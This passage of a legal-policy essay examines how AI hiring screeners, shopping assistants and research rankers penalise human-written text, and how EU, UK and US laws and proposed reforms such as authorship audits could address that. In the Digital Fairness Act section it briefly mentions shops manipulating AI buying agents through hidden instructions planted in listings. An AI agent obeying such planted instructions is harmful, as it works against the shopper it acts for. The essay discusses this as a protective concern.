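The applicant can also ask how the software reached its score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

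That suggestion could help expose AI–AI bias. In *Nowak* (2017), the court had held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, and a cover letter and its score probably are too. The applicant could therefore ask whether the same facts in other words would have passed. To answer, the hospital would have to rescore a reworded letter, which would reveal the bias. But the hospital could choose another form of explanation. If it or the vendor claimed a trade secret, a regulator or court would decide how much the applicant could see.

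The GDPR also requires organisations to process personal data fairly, and this duty is not limited to a list of protected grounds. Applicants expect an employer to judge their experience and perhaps their writing, but not to give points for using a chatbot. A data protection authority could reasonably call such scoring unfair if the employer never disclosed it, though no authority appears to have done so. Fairness is the GDPR duty that best fits discrimination by authorship, because it applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

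### An audit that finds nothing in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Listing "written communication" would probably be enough, but it wouldn't tell candidates that their writing style could affect the result.

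The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women, but not age, disability or authorship. For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates the same ratios as under the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with low ratios.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for clerk jobs at a New York hospital, and applicants in every group are equally qualified. The screening software passes 40 percent of those who used AI to write their cover letters and 25 percent of those who wrote unaided. AI users are then 60 percent more likely to pass, which matches the largest shortlisting advantage in the simulation by Xu and colleagues.

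| Group | Applicants | Used AI | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 600 | 420 | 213 | 35.5% | 1.00 |
| Men | 400 | 260 | 139 | 34.8% | 0.98 |
| Asian | 100 | 80 | 37 | 37.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 140 | 71 | 35.5% | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 200 | 140 | 71 | 35.5% | 0.96 |
| White | 500 | 320 | 173 | 34.6% | 0.94 |
| *Used AI* | 680 | 680 | 272 | 40.0% | 1.00 |
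| *Wrote unaided* | 320 | 0 | 80 | 25.0% | 0.63 |

The published summary would give ratios of 0.94 or higher for sex and race, and the hospital could truthfully say that its tool had done well in an independent audit. The summary would omit the last two rows because nobody collected the data for them. If the software had passed unaided letters at the same rate as the others, 128 of the applicants who wrote them would have gone through instead of 80. The other 48 were rejected because of how they wrote, and the audit can't detect them because they are spread so evenly by sex and race.

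Another weakness of the city's audits is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

### Colorado after the rewrite

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. People who write without AI lose little from this change, because the old law's list of protected traits didn't include authorship. The list did include limited proficiency in English, which might have helped some of them.

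The new law covers job applicants, including the hospital's, although it exempts many other uses of AI in health care. The hospital must tell applicants in advance that it uses the software. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must describe the software's role and explain how to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer. With those details, the applicant would know which product to test or ask researchers to test.

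The applicant can have factual errors in their data corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores", which the law expressly excludes. The right to human review is more useful because the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". A recruiter who met this standard would read the letter instead of checking that the score of 5.5 is below six.

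However, the hospital only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the New York example, the software rejected 648 people. If all of them asked for a review and each took five minutes, a recruiter would need 54 hours. A hospital filling hundreds of jobs can spare that time, but one that bought the software to avoid reading letters would probably dispute that. Applicants also can't tell whether they were rejected because of their wording, so many would have to ask for a review without knowing whether they had a good reason.

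The Colorado law requires vendors to give employers documents that describe their tool's "known limitations" and to tell them about updates likely to change its output significantly. These duties are the part of the law that best fits bias against human-written text. A vendor would have to disclose a penalty on human-written text if it had measured one, but not if it had never tested for it. A vendor that switched models would have to tell the hospital. The company that trained the underlying model has these duties only if it markets or supplies the model for such decisions.

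Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the office can act. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With that staffing, the office is more likely to check whether employers send notices than whether their software marks down certain kinds of prose.

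### California and Texas

The California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions give people rights to notice and access and, in some cases, a right to opt out, as Fisher Phillips explains. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover hiring when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment, as the hospital's software does. But they apply only to for-profit businesses above certain size limits, so an applicant to a nonprofit hospital can't use them.

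An employer can refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess how well people would do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The requirement that the tool work gives the applicant a good argument, because an evaluator that scores the same person 5.5 or 6.3 depending on who wrote the letter isn't measuring ability to do the job, even if it passes every test for race and sex bias. The employer could still refuse the opt-out by letting applicants appeal to a qualified person, though that human review might be what the applicant wanted.

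A newer law, SB 947, doesn't cover job applicants, though it sounds more protective. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, over the objections of the California Chamber of Commerce, which cited compliance costs and possible penalties (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's result or other relevant information. The employer can't use a result that this person can't corroborate or finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

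SB 947 could help an employee whose own written reports or self-assessments scored badly. If software recommended dismissing a clerk because of weak reports, and the manager who reviewed the case found the recommendation misleading because the clerk's work was good, the employer couldn't use it. But the manager could instead corroborate the recommendation from the same reports, without looking at the clerk's other work. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have covered hiring too, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, partly because it overlapped with the privacy agency's rules.

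Texas's AI law wouldn't help the applicant, because its discrimination rule covers only developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Even an employer that deliberately chose software to reject people who write without AI wouldn't violate this rule.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and federal agencies to consider withholding some funds. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes it as hitting California hardest. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so those laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

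Elon Musk's AI company xAI had challenged Colorado's AI legislation in court, and in May Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the start of the state's new law. No order blocking the new law appears to be public.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft federal bill that would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It targets laws on AI development (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). If the bill is read narrowly, the hospital would still have to send notices and offer human review, because those duties concern how an employer uses a tool. Colorado's requirement that vendors disclose known limitations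 would be more likely to be overridden. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill.

### Shopping assistants and paper rankings

These laws mostly do not cover the seller of sewing machines or the scholar. Colorado's law expressly excludes product recommendations and search. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes neither shopping assistants nor tools that rank research papers, and New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion.

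The GDPR comes closest to the seller's case because a sole trader's business data can be personal data. But Article 22 covers only decisions about a person that seriously affect them. One lost sale wouldn't qualify. A marketplace's automatic removal of the seller's account might, but an assistant that keeps recommending the rival's machine is probably making a decision about machines rather than about the seller, even if the seller slowly goes out of business.

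The scholar's legal protection depends on how the ranking is used. If a university used the same tool to compare job candidates' papers, it would count as a hiring tool under the AI Act. When a review team uses it to choose what to read, the scholar has at most a right under the GDPR to request the personal data the team holds, which might include the paper's rank of 85. EU countries can restrict that right for research, and the scholar would first have to find out that the review existed.

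## Rules proposed for AI intermediaries

No law in force clearly requires anyone to check whether an AI intermediary marks down human-written text. Several proposed rules would help, though most were written to address other problems, such as racial disparities or shopping assistants that favor their owner's products. The table shows which harm each proposal addresses and what it would do for the applicant, the seller and the scholar.

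| Proposal | Proposed for | Applicant | Seller | Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by authorship | A related harm: preference among AI writers | Reveals the gap in the actual tool | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Facts scored before prose | Broader aims; no published draft for this harm | Large benefit | Large benefit | Small benefit |
| Normalized style | This harm; no published draft | Some benefit | Some benefit | Some benefit |
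| Separate writing and screening tools | A related harm: self-preference | Little benefit | Some, on marketplaces | Little benefit |
| Neutral ranking | Broader: platforms favoring themselves | Not covered | Covered | Covered if extended to research tools |
| Loyalty to the user | Broader: conflicts of interest | Only through the hospital | Only through the shopper | Only through the review team |
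| Disclosure of what drives choices | Broader: hidden influence on shoppers | Mostly not covered | Only through the shopper | Not covered |
| New protected ground | This harm; no published draft | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban on arbitrary screening criteria | Broader: algorithmic exclusion | Covered | Not covered | Only if used for hiring |
| Shifted burden of proof | Broader: race and sex disparities | Rarely triggered | Not covered | Not covered |
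| Human review | Broader: automated decisions | Helps if someone reads the letter | Impractical | Practical for a sample |
| Free writing tools | This harm; no published draft | Removes most of the gate tax | The same | The same |

### Auditing by authorship

Pagan and colleagues recommend that organisations assessing AI hiring tools repeat an audit like theirs at regular intervals, much as some jurisdictions already require for demographic bias. They argue that employers have to look for AI–AI bias in advance, because it doesn't show up in hiring records as a racial disparity can. An audit for it would also need letters that people wrote unaided.

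To test the hospital's software, an auditor could pay people to write a letter under supervision, without AI, for a job they might really want. A chatbot would then write a second letter from the same CV and the same facts. The software would score both letters several times each, using the hospital's own settings, with nothing to show who wrote which. The writers need to be matched with jobs they might want because the candidates in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues hadn't applied for the jobs, and the researchers warn that a real, motivated application might read differently. The auditor could also have a chatbot polish each person's letter, to see how the software scores AI-assisted letters.

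The hospital rejects everyone who scores under six, so counting the candidates who pass with one letter and fail with the other is more useful than reporting the average gap in points, though the average is simpler to report. Suppose 400 people take part, and 52 pass only with the chatbot's letter while 12 pass only with their own. The net gap is 40 people, or 10 percent of participants. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between 6 and 14 percent.

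No published proposal appears to set a threshold for this gap. The four-fifths rule would be too lax, because a tool would satisfy it by passing 50 percent of candidates with AI-written letters and only 41 percent of the same candidates with letters they wrote themselves. A rule that tolerated any gap too small to be statistically significant would reward vendors for running small audits. A better rule would require the vendor to show that the gap is almost certainly below some limit, such as three percentage points. If 16 percent of candidates get different results from their two letters, as in the example, an audit would need about 1,400 candidates to give an unbiased tool an 80 percent chance of passing.

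The software may favor the chatbot's letters partly because they are better written. To account for this, recruiters could judge the same letters without knowing who wrote them, and the auditor could subtract their preference from the software's, as Laurito and colleagues did. If the software favored the chatbot's letters by ten points and recruiters favored them by four, the vendor would have to explain the remaining six. The auditor would also have to check that the chatbot hadn't invented qualifications.

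An audit's cost would be modest for a large vendor. If 1,400 people each spend 45 minutes on a letter at $25 an hour, the letters cost $26,250. Three recruiters, each spending two minutes on every pair, need 140 hours, which costs $5,600 at $40 an hour. Scoring three versions of each application four times takes 16,800 evaluations, or $168 at one cent each. When the vendor switches models, a new audit can reuse the letters and the recruiters' judgments, so the vendor pays only the $168. Frequent model changes are therefore a reason to keep a good test set rather than to give up on audits. The auditor would have to keep the letters secret, or a vendor could tune its software to them.

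The same method works for product listings and abstracts. An auditor of shopping assistants could also vary prices to measure how much more shoppers end up paying for products with AI-written descriptions. That would supply the evidence of financial loss that a consumer-protection claim now lacks.

New York City's experience suggests that an audit doesn't fix anything by itself. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes two cases that went further. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, settled claims that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers. It paid almost $2.3 million and agreed to have outside experts approved by the plaintiffs validate its future scoring systems. Upstart, an online lender, appointed an independent monitor, who found ways to reduce a racial gap in loan approvals.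 Upstart refused to adopt them because they would make its model less accurate at predicting repayment, although the monitor thought the loss was too small to matter.

A law requiring audits would therefore have to state how much accuracy a company must give up to close a gap. The hospital might not have to give up any, because there is little evidence that a chatbot's wording predicts who will be a good purchasing clerk.

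### Changing what the software reads

The hospital's software could score experience, qualifications and answers to factual questions, and finalize that score before anyone opens the letter. A recruiter could then use the letters to choose between close candidates. Nobody appears to have proposed this as a legal duty to prevent AI–AI bias, but the experiments support it. In tests by Pagan and colleagues, evaluators' agreement on which AI wrote the best letter fell by more than half, to a rank correlation of 0.27, when they also saw the CV.

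This approach suits shopping even better. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (July 2026), a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for a European think tank, proposes building legal duties into the technical protocols through which AI agents and shops exchange data. Busch has in mind duties such as product information and consent. But if a protocol carried price, condition, age and warranty in separate fields, an assistant could compare the seller's machine with the rival's before reading either description. The scholar would gain less, because a review team can reduce an abstract to a few facts only if it already knows which facts matter.

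The main drawback is for people whose strengths don't fit into a form. A former restaurant manager who bought supplies for ten years might explain in a letter why that prepared them for a hospital job, but score badly on "years as a purchasing clerk". The hospital could let candidates add a short statement that only a recruiter reads. Applicants also describe their own experience in a CV, so style could still affect the score unless the form asks for dates, systems and quantities.

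Another design would have a model rewrite every letter in the same plain style before the evaluator sees it, so that applicants who wrote unaided would no longer stand out. However, Pappalardo's experiment showed how often models add unsupported claims when they rewrite résumés, and here an applicant might win or lose a job because of a sentence they never wrote. Some applicants would also object to a machine rewriting their letters at all. It would be safer to have the software extract a list of claims, each linked to the applicant's own words, and score only the list. Either way, an auditor would have to check that the bias hadn't moved into the rewriting or the extraction.

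Pagan and colleagues advise separating writing tools from screening tools, which addresses the narrower problem of self-preference, where a model favors its own output. Applicants could still choose the employer's model themselves. And because models largely share a preference for AI prose, someone who writes unaided would be no better off if the hospital bought its evaluator from a different developer.

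### Neutral rankings

A duty of neutrality would forbid an AI intermediary from ranking people or products by anything irrelevant to the choice. The closest existing model is the UK's fair ranking requirement for Google, which a legislature could extend to other shopping assistants and research tools.

A long-standing objection to such duties is that no ranking is neutral. Ranking by price favors sellers with low costs, and ranking by reviews favors established sellers. A narrower rule avoids much of this difficulty by requiring only that, on average, a product's rank stays the same when a different author describes the same facts, which an audit can test. The company could reply that clear descriptions help shoppers. They do, but then shoppers' own choices should show the same preference as the ranking, and in the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, people's choices did not.

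In the United States, a company that ranks listings or papers might also challenge a duty of neutrality by claiming that its rankings are protected speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expressive, and that a state may not interfere merely to create what it considers a better balance of speech.

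The First Amendment argument would be weaker for AI–AI bias than for content moderation. Social media companies had written rules about what they would carry, while nobody at an AI company decided that products with AI-written descriptions should rank higher. The majority in Moody v. NetChoice did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, suggested that the connection to protected human expression might be weaker if a company leaves the judgment to AI. A company could strengthen its argument by adopting a written policy of favoring polished descriptions, but it would then have to defend that policy to its customers.

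Hiring decisions are easier to regulate than the vendor's scores. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected a law firm's argument that freedom of expression and association allowed it to refuse women as partners. A rule about whom the hospital rejects also regulates conduct. A rule about what score the vendor may give is more open to challenge, since the vendor can call the score its opinion of a letter. Legislators could reduce the risk of a challenge by regulating how employers use the scores.

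Disclosure rules raise a separate free-speech question. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can often require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. The number of people who pass with each kind of letter seems to qualify. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A statute that required vendors to publish audit figures would be legally safer than one that made them describe their products as biased.

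### Loyalty to the user

Doctors, lawyers and trustees owe fiduciary duties, which require them to put their clients' interests before their own. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies holding people's data should owe similar duties to their users. Under such a rule, the operator of a shopping assistant could not recommend a worse product to earn a commission from its maker.

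The most developed European proposal is a set of model rules on digital assistants, which members of the European Law Institute adopted in April 2025. The Institute is an independent organisation that drafts proposals for law reform, so its rules have no legal force unless a legislature or the parties to a contract adopt them. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, the rules cover both the contract under which a consumer gets an assistant and the contracts that the consumer then makes with its help. Article 6 requires that the consumer have a chance to confirm or object to a purchase, or to opt out. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest. According to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, a follow-up project with the UN's trade law commission is drafting contract terms for companies to use and runs until March 2027.

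The fiduciary duty of care fits AI–AI bias better than the duty of loyalty does. The duty of loyalty addresses conflicts of interest, but an operator may earn nothing when its assistant picks a product for its AI-written description. The assistant has done its job badly, which the duty of care covers. A legislature that wanted to protect shoppers should therefore require operators to test for foreseeable errors as well as avoid commissions.

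The seller is not the assistant's client and would benefit only because a careful assistant considers a good machine fairly. The hospital's applicant is in a similar position, since the software works for the hospital. A weaker candidate whose unaided letter received a low score could not complain of disloyalty. If the low score caused the hospital to miss a better clerk, only the hospital could complain.

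The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of online companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. This objection matters more when a developer sells writing subscriptions and profits when people learn that unaided text does badly than when the preference is accidental and brings in no revenue.

The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* also includes a non-discrimination principle, under which a shop can't turn consumers away for using digital assistants. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the project's leaders, likewise lists "non-discrimination against ADM" among a set of guiding principles. People who write without AI need almost the reverse, so a legislature could add that businesses may not disadvantage people for not using an assistant. That rule would need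 exceptions, since an online-only shop can hardly promise the same service by post.

### Telling people what drives a choice

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would set the EU's first rules for AI agents that make contracts for consumers. It is a general law on how businesses treat consumers, and it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules on matters such as manipulative website design and influencer marketing. The European Commission published the proposal on November 11, 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate it. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the summary of the text in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues write in *Digitalregeln* (2026) that the whole Act is due to be binding by 2030 at the latest.

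Articles 26 and 27 cover software that can make decisions and act with legal effect on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that a business offering such an agent would have to give consumers clear tools for setting its parameters. When consumers first used the agent, they would have to choose among three settings:

- approve every contract
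- approve only certain kinds, such as those above a maximum price
- let the agent buy without approval

The agent's supplier would also have a duty to provide information, which Busch says should keep agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly work for someone else.

If a shopper can tell the agent to buy the cheapest working machine with a one-year warranty, prose style has less influence on the choice. But an assistant that recommends products but can't buy them may fall outside these two articles. Article 10 of the proposal might cover it, since it would ban any online interface designed or operated in a way likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Because that wording depends on the likely effect, an accidental preference could perhaps count, though the article is mainly about manipulative website design. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent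 of worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements.

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) covers only commercial practices between businesses and consumers, so it would not help the applicant or the scholar. The seller is a business and would depend on shoppers or regulators to enforce the Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would give even shoppers enough protection where AI agents are involved.

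Busch argues in the CERRE paper that waiting to regulate agents is now a bigger risk than acting early, because the EU's platform laws arrived after a few companies had already come to dominate. Busch accepts, though, that early rules could misjudge where the technology is going. Busch also warns that EU law protects people from manipulative design but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them, which a shop could manipulate with hidden instructions. A ban on such manipulation might help the seller against a rival who planted instructions for AI buyers in a listing, but not against one who merely had a chatbot write the listing. Busch's views carry weight in this debate but shouldn't be counted several times, because Busch also helped lead the European Law Institute's project and the Commission's impact assessment relies on Busch's work.

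The UK has chosen guidance instead of new legislation. The CMA has told businesses how existing consumer law applies to AI agents. According to TLT's *Agentic AI*, businesses shouldn't overstate what an agent can do, and should be open about using AI where that might affect a consumer's decision. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* notes that the guidance has no statutory force but shows how the CMA intends to enforce the law. The CMA expects businesses to test an agent's outputs and correct problems quickly, and it won't accept technical complexity as an excuse. An online shop that learned of a preference for AI-written listings and ignored it would have a weak defence. The ICO's work matters more for the applicant. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions in March 2026 and is preparing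 a statutory code.

New disclosure duties would have the same weakness as the existing ones, because a company can't disclose a preference it hasn't measured. It would be useful for a seller to know, for example, that a system recommends listings written with AI 12 percent more often than equivalent listings written by people, but the company could only learn this from an audit.

Disclosing who wrote a text can also do harm. Haverals and Martin found that models shifted toward whichever text was labeled as human-written, so an "I used AI" checkbox could shift the penalty from unaided writers to AI users, including disabled people who need the help. Pagan and colleagues suggest studying whether mandatory disclosure changes how evaluators behave. Until that has been studied, an employer that collects this information should keep it from the evaluator, much as employers ask about race on a separate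 form. The machine-readable marks that EU law now requires on AI-generated text raise the same problem if screening software can read them.

### Changing anti-discrimination law

The most direct reform would make authorship a protected ground, though no legislature appears to be considering this. A workable version would probably protect both people who use AI writing tools and people who don't, with an exception where writing or skill with AI is a real requirement of the job. If it protected only unaided writers, employers could still reject a dyslexic applicant for relying on a chatbot.

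Opponents would say that the new ground puts a habit on the same list as race and disability, and that it would invite lawsuits from anyone with a low score. Supporters could answer by limiting the ground to automated screening, where one hidden preference affects thousands of people. A recruiter who disliked chatbot prose could then still act on that dislike.

A general ban on arbitrary criteria in high-stakes screening would avoid arguments about which groups deserve protection. It would put into law Creel and Hellman's concern about large-scale exclusion. An employer that uses automated screening would have to show that each criterion with a large effect on the result has some connection to the job. In US law, this would extend the duty to justify a selection method to cases without a racial or other protected disparity.

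That would be expensive. A validation study takes months, and a small employer may not hire enough clerks in a decade to do one. The ban would also make judges decide whether many ordinary hiring preferences are sensible, which they have long been reluctant to do. Legislators could limit the ban to vendors and large employers, and treat a tool as lawful if it scores only job-related facts or has recently passed an authorship audit. Most employers would probably choose to meet one of these two tests instead of doing a validation study, and either would remove much of the bias.

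*Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment* (Alcorn, 2026), published in a Case Western Reserve University law journal, proposes changes to how plaintiffs prove discrimination under Title VII. Courts could treat the whole algorithmic system as the employment practice the plaintiff must identify. Once the plaintiff showed a significant disparity, the employer would have to disclose limited information and validate its tool. Alcorn also calls for new audits after material changes to a model and for safe harbors, which protect companies that follow set procedures.

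These changes would solve several problems that Derek Mobley has faced, but they require a disparity between groups that Title VII protects. AI–AI bias often produces only a small disparity between those groups, so the hospital's burden would rarely increase. A legislature could choose a different trigger, such as a test showing that the same candidate gets different results with human-written and AI-written letters. The applicant with scores of 5.5 and 6.3 would seem to meet that requirement.

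But one pair of scores isn't enough. Pagan and colleagues found that repeated scores for the same application varied, with a standard deviation of up to about half a point. With that much variation, the scores of two equally good letters would differ by 0.8 points or more about a quarter of the time. If the software scored each letter four times, the averages would differ by that much only about 2 percent of the time. Applicants can't make the hospital's software run eight times, so the law would have to give them, or a regulator acting for them, access to a test version. Vendors would object that competitors could use the access to copy their product. Limiting the number of tests and letting only regulators or approved auditors run them would address most of that concern.

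Alcorn's proposals also face an obstacle in the United States, where the federal government considers much of disparate-impact law unconstitutional. A rule triggered by whether a human or an AI wrote a text would avoid that dispute, because an employer wouldn't have to consider anyone's race or sex to close the gap in how the two kinds of text are treated.

### Human review and free writing tools

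Other proposals would help the people being evaluated without changing the evaluator. Alcorn would forbid employers to reject anyone by software alone and give applicants explanations and a right to appeal. Rodriguez de las Heras's principles also include human review of significant decisions.

Reviewers tend to defer to a score they have already seen, and reading every letter would cancel the savings that led the hospital to buy the software. Sampling costs less. Suppose the software rejects 300 people, and a recruiter reads 60 of their applications, chosen at random, without seeing the scores. At five minutes each, this takes five hours. If the recruiter would have passed nine of the 60, the software probably rejected about 45 such candidates in total, and the hospital has good reason to read the rest. The rejected applications are the right ones to check because, as Pagan and colleagues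 point out, an interview will usually expose a weaker candidate whom the software passed by mistake, but a strong candidate whom it rejected never gets an interview.

The scholar would benefit from the same practice. If the review team read 34 of the 340 abstracts below its cut-off and found three relevant papers, it could estimate that it had missed about 30. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 6 to 80, but even 6 would justify reading further. The practice would not help the seller, because a shopper is unlikely to check dozens of rejected sewing machines.

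Free access to AI writing tools would be the cheapest measure. A hospital could put a writing assistant in its application form, a marketplace could offer one to every seller, and public libraries could provide them to everyone else. This would help people who can't afford a subscription. It would remove the financial part of the gate tax, but people would still have to spend time checking their drafts.

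It also leaves the evaluator's preference for AI-written text in place. Anyone whose religion, disability or conviction rules out using AI would still get the lower score, and would find it harder to argue that the hospital had left them no alternative. If the assistant in the form ran on the same model as the evaluator, the hospital would be combining two roles that Pagan and colleagues advise keeping apart. And if every letter came from the same assistant, the hospital would receive several hundred polished summaries of CVs it already had, and would have little reason to keep asking for letters.

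### Employers who want polished prose

Many employers prefer a well-written letter, and the law generally lets them act on that preference. Rules on AI intermediaries could allow this too. An audit that subtracts recruiters' preferences from the tool's wouldn't penalise the tool for favouring clear writing as much as recruiters do. A hospital that needs a clerk who writes well could ask applicants to write a short email to a supplier under supervision, and have someone who knows the job judge it.

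The employer can't reasonably claim a preference it doesn't know it has. The hospital asked only for software to find good clerks, and the vendor chose a model that happened to favor letters with longer words and a chatbot's rhythm. If the hospital saw the audit figures and kept the software because it liked the letters that ranked highest, that would at least be its own decision, and it could tell applicants about the preference before they wrote.
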